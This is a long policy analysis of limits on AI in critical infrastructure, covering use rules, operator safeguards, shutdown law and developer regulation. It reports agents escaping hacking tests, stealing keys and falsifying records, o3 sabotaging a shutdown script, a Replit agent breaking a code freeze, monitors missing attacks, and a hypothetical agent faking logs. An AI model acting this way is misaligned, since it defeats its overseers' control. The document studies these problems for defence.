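Restrictions on use could do more in the laboratory, because nearly all the break-ins in 2026 began with people telling agents to hack. A feasible rule would have banned hacking exercises on any computer with a route to the internet and required someone other than the contractor to check the connection first. This would have stopped the incidents that Anthropic and Google disclosed, since both companies say the agents got out through a connection that someone had left open by mistake. But OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a flaw in a service they were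 allowed to use, so the rule would have had to forbid the exercise itself to stop them. Forbidding such exercises would deprive governments of a way to learn what AI systems can do. In December, governments learned from them that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened company network.

This argument is weaker for agents in ordinary service because the escapes happened in hacking tests. It will become stronger if more agents receive broad goals and internet access.

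### Competition wears limits down

In NSPM-11, Trump justified faster adoption of military AI partly by claiming that America's competitors use it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The administration also asked Congress to raise the budget of its working group on autonomous warfare from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Under these conditions, a military official who proposes a new limit has to explain why competitors won't benefit from it.

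Competition between suppliers has a similar effect. If eight companies could each provide a model for some use, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Fudan University's analysis makes the same point about the Pentagon's eight agreements, which officials present as a way to avoid dependence on one company. The more suppliers the military has, the less any one of them can enforce its own limits. Contract terms are therefore the weakest kind of use rule, whereas a law that binds the buyer applies whichever model the buyer picks.

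Laws and directives can also allow exceptions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has revised its AI policy so that its chief AI officer may waive any of its requirements, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy. A prohibition that one official can lift works more like an approval procedure, though some power to waive rules is sensible because no drafter foresees every case.

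Between countries the main difficulty is verification. A state gains from secretly breaking an agreement if

g > q × c

where g is what the forbidden capability is worth to it, q is the chance that the others find out, and c is what discovery would cost it. If discovery costs ten times what cheating gains, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter. The nuclear treaties of the Cold War kept q high by limiting things that people could see or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off.

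AI systems have no distinctive signature for inspectors to detect, and a rule about use is especially hard to verify because the same program on the same computer may do permitted work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon. Inspectors would need to see the code that is running, and Lin considers it fairly easy for a determined government to disguise what that code is for. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be fundamentally unverifiable. If the chance of detecting a violation is close to zero, no realistic penalty deters cheating.

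This is convincing for capabilities that give one side an advantage over the other, such as software that finds submarines. It matters much less for rules that mainly protect the country that adopts them. The United States has reason to keep false information from a chatbot out of its own warning system whatever China does, so Lin thinks governments should limit their own use without waiting for a treaty. Biden and Xi could agree on human control of nuclear launches partly because neither wanted to give that control away. Shanahan calls automated launch "relatively easy to proscribe", but such a pledge forbids little that anyone was planning. The pledge may still matter later, since a government that fears a surprise attack can change its mind. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed its leaders, although a few officers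 reportedly remained in the chain.

Limits can grow stronger as well as weaker. Section 1638 became law, and the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted a ban on AI launch decisions in June, five days after Trump rescinded the Biden guidance. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senator Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the committee's text, is in line to chair the committee from January.

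### The cases so far

The table applies the same questions to the main incidents from earlier sections. For the incidents that involved no AI, a "use rule" means a rule about where and how people could use the software.

| Case | Did a use rule exist? | Could one have prevented the failure? | What else was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted Replit database, 2025 | Yes, a freeze on changes, which the agent broke | Yes, if it had kept the agent off live data | Separate test and live databases |
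| Amazon's coding agent, 2025 (cause disputed) | Yes, the agent normally asked for approval | Yes, a second person's review of live changes | Narrower permissions |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, agents were to work alone in a closed environment | Only a ban on the exercise | Stronger barriers, live monitoring, a quicker response |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | In part, the exercises had fictional targets | Yes, a ban on such tests on connected machines | A check of the connection |
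| Report on the Chinese ship, 2026 | No common standard for checking AI output | Probably, if it had required a source for each AI claim | Disclosure that AI had helped |
| School at Minab, 2026 | Yes, on weapons, but people chose and approved the target | Unlikely, the wrong entry was years older than the AI | A link between the analyst's note and the target database, and time to check |
| American false alarm, 1979 | None that kept exercises off the live warning computer | Yes, a ban on exercise data there | A separate site for tests |
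| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Not relevant | No, the satellites were doing their proper job | A second kind of sensor |
| Ohio blackout, 2003 | Not relevant | No, the alarm software was doing its proper job | A test that alarms still arrived |
| Flash crash, 2010 | No rule against selling programs that ignored the price | Perhaps, but other programs amplified the fall | Trading halts that covered the whole market |
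| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes, brokers had to have automatic limits on orders | No, Knight had not followed the rule it had | Software that enforced the limits |

The verdicts are judgements, and a lawyer for any of the organisations could dispute some of them. The row on Minab is the most likely to change, because the Pentagon's full report may explain what its investigators meant by over-reliance on AI.

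A rule on use would very probably have prevented the failure in four of the 11 cases. For Amazon's coding agent, the rule would have been that a second person must review changes to live systems. In the other three cases, the Replit database, Anthropic's tests and the 1979 alarm, someone had connected software to a live system that it did not need for its task, and the rule would have been not to make that connection. Programmers do not need an agent to work on a customer's only copy of the data, a hacking exercise with a fictional target does not need the internet, and the people running the 1979 training scenario did not need the computer that handled real warnings. Following the rule in these three cases would have been little more than an inconvenience, and it would not have required anyone to understand the software.

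In the cases where a use rule would have failed, the use was harder to give up. A grid needs alarms, and a country with nuclear weapons needs sensors. Those systems were used where they were needed, but their information was wrong. A utility that bans AI from its alarms avoids errors made by AI, but it goes back to the kind of software that failed in Ohio and to a thousand alarms an hour, which operators cannot read. Whether that is safer depends on whether the AI would hide important alarms more often than tired operators would overlook them, and no utility has published a comparison.

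## What can operators build in, and could a failing system be stopped in time?

A utility that uses AI in its control room still chooses what the AI can reach and what will catch its mistakes. Stix and colleagues frame those choices as three questions, one each about the deployment context (the task and where the AI does it), the system's affordances (its tools and connections), and its permissions.

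### Three questions about one agent

Suppose a supplier offers a grid company an AI agent for its control room. The agent would draw up switching plans, investigate faults and answer operators' questions. The supplier's version has access to the internet, staff e-mail and the system that operates the circuit breakers. It is allowed to open breakers, change relay settings, correct the grid diagram, and send its plans directly to the program that buys reserve power.

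Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time make the malfunction likely to spread. A control room meets both conditions, but the AI's task matters as much as where it is used. Transcribing old documents for an army, for example, has lower stakes than helping to choose its targets. The grid company can therefore keep the agent but have it prepare the next day's plans instead of advising during emergencies, which gives operators hours to find a mistake. The company should also check which other systems would act on the agent's output. It finds that the purchasing program could make a wrong purchase based on a faulty plan before anyone had read the plan, so it cuts that link.

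For each tool or connection, the company asks whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. Planning needs the grid diagram, work orders, forecasts and simulation software. It does not need e-mail, access to the breakers, or the web, since staff can copy the forecasts in. Removing a connection protects more than forbidding its use, because an agent with no route to the breakers has to find a flaw to reach them instead of just disregarding an instruction. The company also has to look for indirect routes, because OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a package store they were allowed to use.

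An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. On a power grid, it may propose a change to relay settings but not make one. It may report an error in the grid diagram but not correct it, because an agent that can edit the diagram could make its own bad plan pass every check based on that diagram. It may not alter its logs. Stix and colleagues apply the same principle to an assistant that manages an e-mail inbox. They remove its permission to delete messages because archiving them does the same job and the user can undo it. They also ask whether the assistant should be able to request more permissions. In a control room, such requests could go to an engineer who is not on shift, since a persuasive system would find a tired operator easier to persuade.

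| Question | What the company removes | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Live advice in emergencies, the link to the purchasing program | Operators acting on a bad answer within seconds, purchases based on an unread plan | A bad plan survives the evening's review |
| Tools and connections | Internet, e-mail, the route to the breakers | The agent operating equipment or wandering into other organisations' systems | Staff copy in a document that contains false information |
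| Permissions | Changes to relay settings, the grid diagram and logs | Unnoticed loss of protection, missing evidence | An engineer approves a bad proposal |

Asking all three questions does not catch a plan based on an outdated diagram. It might also miss an attacker who plants instructions in a work order, a danger that was deliberately left out of the e-mail example.

Limiting the agent makes it less useful, as Stix and colleagues admit. The grid company has given up the agent's fastest functions, which were probably what the supplier was selling, and a competitor that keeps them may run its grid more cheaply. Swissgrid made the opposite choice for similar reasons when it turned its adviser into an autopilot. The last step in Apollo's checklist is to judge whether the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. The checklist gives no way to measure either, though it rules out a few uses, such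 as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefit. It is most valuable if a company repeats it when something changes, such as when the supplier updates the model, which the company's own change procedures may miss.

### Safeguards that work without the AI

Engineers in older industries assume that any component will eventually fail, so they add protection that does not depend on it. The Therac-20 radiation machine had faulty software, but it also had separate protective circuits, so the fault blew fuses and hurt nobody. Its successor, the Therac-25, ran some of the same faulty code, but the manufacturer left out those circuits and relied on the software. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died.

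A grid's relays and automatic power cuts are hard limits of the same type. They stop a single extreme command whether it comes from an AI, a hacker or a careless engineer, but they are much worse at stopping harm that builds up from small, permitted steps. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down had a limit on each push, but it could push again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. An agent that may shift 5 MW at a time can shift 500 MW in a hundred steps, so the limit has to cover the total. Hard limits also depend on sensors. In Puerto Rico, relays that received false readings disconnected four healthy lines.

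The off switch needs the same independence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, on whether models would let a script shut them down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not end it in every model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but an operator does not have to rely on the model's cooperation if the switch cuts the agent's connection from a machine that the agent cannot reach.

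A backup protects against a defect only if it does not have the same defect. When FirstEnergy's main alarm computer failed in 2003, the stalled alarm software moved to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. The Space Shuttle guarded against this by running the same flight software on four computers and a separately written program on a fifth, which could land the vehicle if the other four failed together. A second system also brings failures of its own. The Shuttle's backup never had to take over in flight, but a timing mismatch between the two sets of software delayed the first launch by two days in April 1981.

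In a control room, conventional simulation software is a better check on a language model than a second language model, because models from different suppliers tend to make the same mistakes. But a bad plan will pass the simulation if the software uses the same outdated grid diagram as the model. To catch that error, someone has to compare the diagram with the grid itself, by phoning the maintenance crew or reading a meter that does not feed the diagram.

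Staged release limits how many systems a defect can reach before anyone notices it. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all its customers at once and has since begun to release such files in stages. If the file had gone to 1% of the machines first, and staff had stopped the release there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, a trial is likely to miss a defect with a rare trigger. A defect that appears once a year on average has about an 8% chance of appearing during a one-month trial, and for a grid the trigger might be a storm that comes once in ten years.

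If the release goes wrong, the company can go back to the earlier version, but that does not reverse what the software has done. Going back can also make things worse, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working. With agents, what one version creates can remain after that version is replaced. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created.

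The last resort is people who can do the work by hand. After hackers attacked three Ukrainian power companies in 2015, staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers themselves. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

Evidence from aviation suggests that thinking skills fade before manual ones. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most of the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, and grid operators may differ. But if the pattern holds, operators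 who have relied on a switching assistant for years will remember how to open a breaker but be slower to work out which one to open. A useful drill would therefore take away the assistant and make them plan, which takes much more staff time than a drill at the controls.

Manual skill does not help with a failure that is over in milliseconds or one that nobody has noticed. It also cannot replace software that does more than people can, such as reading a thousand alarms an hour.

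### Preparing for an emergency

When these safeguards fail, someone has to notice, decide it is an emergency, and act. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found weaknesses at each step. Detection relied on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Ordinary security measures such as firewalls might not contain a system that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended regular exercises for AI developers, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better tracking of computing resources.

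The incidents of 2026 suggest that detecting a failure can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, but only about a day after its own alert to stop them and work out what had happened. AI monitors should speed up detection, but they miss many attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks got through every time, and the monitors caught only eight of the 40 every time. These results come from a report on a model released early in the year, so the monitors may have improved since.

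The Institute for Security and Technology proposes listing warning signs in advance, much as intelligence agencies do to detect an enemy's preparations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, efforts by a system to preserve itself, unauthorised acquisition of resources, gradual drift in behaviour, and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The signs observed are then used to set a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across incidents. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

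The scale would give governments and companies a common vocabulary, which Somani and colleagues found missing, but it is harder to apply than it looks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, which suggests level 1, but they also stole login keys, falsified some of their records and copied data from a real company, which suggests level 4. The levels depend on a separation between research and the outside world that did not hold in the July attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who published in February, take no position on the current level. They concede that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond.

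The list has a different gap for utilities, because nearly all the signs on it point to misalignment, and a pure malfunction may produce none of them. An assistant working from an outdated diagram, for example, does not scheme, deceive or acquire anything. Its operators need more routine indicators, such as how often its forecasts are wrong or how often its estimate of the grid's state differs from meter readings.

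Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the response should depend on the cause. In an accidental incident, people lose control because of how systems and people interact. Several AI systems might respond to each other too fast for anyone to supervise, or people might have depended on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to do without it. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interruptions that people can reset quickly, like a trading halt or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Because an adversarial AI adapts to whatever people do, Gruetzemacher instead recommends a planned series of escalating steps, with officials authorising each one. The steps start with isolating particular machines and can end with shutting down power supplies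 and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

The distinction is sound, but operators may not know the cause when they have to decide. Anthropic needed about two months to conclude that its cases involved misalignment as well as a faulty connection. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification. The practical course for an operator is probably to trip the circuit-breaker at once, since that causes little disruption and can be reversed, and to investigate before resetting it. Gruetzemacher insists on investigating before a reset in adversarial incidents, because an AI may have left dormant copies that start again when people relax. OpenAI's experience supports this, because its agents had a new channel by the evening after it repaired the package store and resumed testing.

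### Cutting the power

If everything else fails, people commonly suppose that someone can pull the plug. In a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine whether American authorities could do so quickly, and conclude that they could not do it lawfully. They set out the possible responses as a ladder, with a reason why each might fail:

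1. The developer or the company using the AI detects the problem. The system may be concealing what it does, or nobody may be watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from the network and cancels its logins. It may hold logins that no one knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on computers that the developer does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
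5. The authorities force internet companies to cut the data centre off. They would have to reach many firms, and one missed route would be enough to defeat them.
6. The utility cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the computers running, or the agent may have moved to computers abroad.

The ladder's later steps matter in a moderately severe case, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no way to switch the adapted agent off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also creates new logins for itself and sends the firm falsified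 logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. This would have seemed far-fetched in 2025. Agents have since broken into outside organisations, left accounts for one another and falsified some of their records, though no known agent has done all of this for weeks in commercial use.

They argue that the realistic route to a shutdown is then a court order, and they identify five ways it could fail. One is that the authorities may be unable to find the computers. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where a company could have built it.

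Operators can also build in backup power. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres kept running after they lost the grid. In Virginia, about 70 data centres switched to backup supplies when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did the same in February 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. After a substation fire in the state's Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to state regulators cited in bobgottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, a Substack post.

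Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 46 planned data centres, with about 30% of all planned US capacity, are meant to supply their own electricity. On-site generation is the main source at 12 projects, according to *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026). To cut the power at such sites, the authorities would have to stop the gas supply as well as the grid connection, then wait for any diesel to run out.

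Of the remaining obstacles, the paper gives the most detail on the law. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), electricity law was not written for urgently cutting power to a building because of what its computers are doing to people elsewhere. The main federal emergency power, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, allows the energy secretary to compel companies to generate electricity or connect to one another. Regulations define the emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity, which does not cover a runaway AI agent. A federal appeals court has also read the section narrowly, as a last resort for immediate threats to the grid, according to the law firm Benesch's summary, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

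The government does use emergency orders on data centres, but these orders leave the computers running. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that it issued six that applied to the grid operator PJM between May and July 2026. They let grid operators make data centres switch to their own generators during heatwaves.

The main limit of the argument, which Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, is that cutting the power will not stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Cutting the power therefore matters only if the authorities know where the agent is, it cannot easily move, and the owner cannot or will not act. In the known cases, the people in charge of the machines did act once they had noticed. A judge could also order the data centre's operator to switch off the computers, which would make the backup generators irrelevant if the operator complied.

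### Delays compared with deadlines

Suppose lawyers obtain a court order to cut the building's power 12 hours after they ask for it, the utility disconnects the building at once, and the generators have 48 hours of fuel. The computers would stop 60 hours after the request. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had administrator-level access within 13 hours, CrowdStrike's faulty file did its damage in 78 minutes, and the overloaded line in the imagined control room left 15 minutes to act, so the power cut would come too late in all three cases.

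It could still help against a slow failure like the one in the Brown scenario. But that agent had been at work for weeks before anyone knew, so 60 hours would add little to the delay, and finding the agent a week earlier would save more time than a perfect shutdown law. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies build an off switch into their AI systems, according to *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article that opposes the bill. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Rep. Ted Lieu, who co-introduced the bill, also supports a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents to a federal department, which would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Those deadlines can help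 governments learn from an incident, but it would usually be over by then.

A utility can protect itself without going to court. If its own assistant malfunctions, the utility can cut its link to the supplier without shutting down the supplier's data centre. If somebody else's agent has broken in, the utility can cancel the stolen logins and close its outside connections. Salesforce sells a tool that does roughly this by blocking the logins an agent depends on. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. The company says a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for logins the tool knows about, and the agent in the Brown scenario had created others.

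### What a shutdown costs

People hesitate to switch off a system that a hospital or a grid relies on, and they are often right to. Let p be the chance that an alarm about the AI is genuine, L the loss if a genuine failure continues, and C the cost of stopping the system. If stopping it would prevent the loss, stopping is the better choice when

p × L > C

With L at $500 million and C at $50 million, managers should stop the system if they think the alarm is more than 10% likely to be genuine. If practised staff and a conventional backup cut the cost of a shutdown to $5 million, the threshold falls to 1%, and managers can act sooner, on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about whole countries. Leaders who know that people can get through a shutdown of networks or power are more likely to order one in time, so reserves of food and medicines and spare power supplies also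 make dangerous AI easier to contain.

The harm a shutdown causes depends heavily on how precisely people can target it. Cutting power to a shared data centre to stop one agent also stops every other tenant's computers, which may include those holding a hospital's records. When a developer withdraws a model, every user loses it. If 200 hospitals and 30 utilities use one model and the defect affects only grid diagrams, the hospitals lose a working tool unnecessarily. A false alarm or an intruder could also trigger a switch that powerful and cut off all 230 organisations at once. Many small switches, each controlled by the organisation that uses the AI, would probably be safer.

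Shutting off AI in small parts does not help a hospital that has no other way to work. In one scenario collected by Stix and colleagues, AI systems seize control of energy supplies and cause longer and longer blackouts. Governments then pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and the resulting decline in public services adds to the unrest. The team estimates the damage at about $2.26 trillion, assuming that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. That estimate covers only the blackouts, not the cost of withdrawing AI.

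A utility can estimate its own figure by switching the agent off for a shift on a quiet weekday, and a hospital can do the same one ward at a time. Staff who cannot get through that shift would not manage in a real failure either, but they learn this while they can still turn the agent back on.

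## Would limits on the AI models themselves close the gap?

A utility can cut an AI agent's connections and practise working without it, but it cannot repair the model or see what the developer learned while training it. Governments could therefore regulate the developers. The mildest rules would make companies test their models and report failures. Stricter rules would require outside audits or ban the release of models that lack certain safeguards. The most drastic would cap models' capabilities or halt development.

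### Testing, reporting and release

Reporting helps most against a defect that one customer encounters before the others. Suppose 100 utilities use the same switching assistant, and a rare fault in the model affects each of them once in ten years on average, at independent times. The first utility will encounter the fault after about five weeks on average. If it tells the developer, the developer can warn the other 99. If a particular date triggers the fault everywhere at once, the developer has no chance to warn the others.

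Tests before release find the more common faults. If a model answers 10,000 test questions without an error, its error rate on such questions is probably below 3 in 10,000. But if 100 utilities each ask it 50 questions a day, a model with an error rate just below that would still give one or two wrong answers a day. The developer also can't test for a mistake in one company's grid diagram.

Misalignment is harder to test for, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Outside auditors can still check how a company tests its models and how its staff respond to alerts. OpenAI staff let a test run continue after an alert about two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who questioned that decision at the time might have prevented the attack.

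Experts think highly of such measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 steps that developers could take against four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that sharing incident reports would be effective, 62% to 87% said the same of outside audits before release, and 51% to 78% said so of thresholds that would trigger an immediate halt. These are opinions, and the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would enforce it.

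Outsiders can also fail or run into limits. Irregular, whose machines had the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, was an outside firm. METR had much closer access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, but some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk were redacted from the published version.

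Some developers already set conditions for releasing their own models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The second requirement matters more for the break-ins of 2026, because nearly all of them happened during tests, and a condition on release takes effect too late to stop an agent from escaping the laboratory.

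### The rules by December 2026

The European Union and California have rules for developers in force, and more American rules are coming. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the White House's dates.

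| Rule | Status | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but it explains how to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Assess risks including loss of control, usually with independent evaluators; report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
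| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

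None of these sets a fixed ceiling on capability, though companies that sign the EU Code promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Under the White House accord, minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may have to start work without knowing what standard to apply.

California's law focuses on the most dramatic failures. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and a model's evasion of control. OpenAI's agents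 might fall under the deception clause, because they falsified records. A blackout that began with an outdated grid diagram probably would not count as a critical safety incident, however many people it harmed.

The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that. Read literally, California's duties for each frontier model would not apply to those models, though a company that has trained even one larger model must still publish a framework. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws wrongly assumed the scale of training would remain a good measure of capability.

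### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits that change over time on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing. The statement names no regulator or penalty.

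OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a way to measure the threshold. Before a language model learns to be an assistant, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

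−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A better predictor has a lower loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

That uncertainty is the best argument for the measure. A test of hacking ability can find only hacking ability, but a limit on loss could stop a developer before a model gained an ability that nobody had thought to test. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific monitoring milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the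 proposal does not specify the first limit or a date.

Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to relying on the measure. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

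| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects companies to game any number that becomes a limit, and to put more effort into reinforcement learning if a rule restricts only pretraining. Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase its score, as happened with OpenAI's agents, so a badly chosen limit could increase misalignment.

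The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Pachocki lists as one of the measure's weaknesses that it doesn't account for later training, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan prefers to combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

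Neither measure shows how dangerous a model is. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models behaved somewhat better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger models really are better aligned, a ceiling would hold back an improvement. But Kaplan acknowledges that the scores may partly reflect larger models being better at recognising tests, and the case for a ceiling is stronger if that is the whole explanation.

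### Slowing down

Anthropic has tried a milder measure on itself. Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

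Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough, because one company that ignores them could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law he wants. Developers would assess risks when they start training a model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Licensed testers or government agencies would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors.

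Covering internal use would close a gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The waiting period would not have stopped them, because it exempts safety work and the attack grew out of safety tests. A law would also help competitors slow down together. If they do so by private agreement, authorities may treat it as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

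### Keeping a halt possible

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments could still stop AI development if they decided to. The halt it describes would ban training above a set amount of computing. Governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Rival states would check one another's compliance.

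Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government also cannot prove to others that it has deleted every copy.

The paper lists 15 ways to lose the option. Chips could spread too widely to track, or companies could learn to train across many small sites. Someone could release a dangerous model, or states could refuse inspections. Barnett considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms. By published estimates, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally long training run would need only 100 after about six years at the slower rate, or after 20 months at the faster one. Inspectors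 would have much more trouble finding 100 chips.

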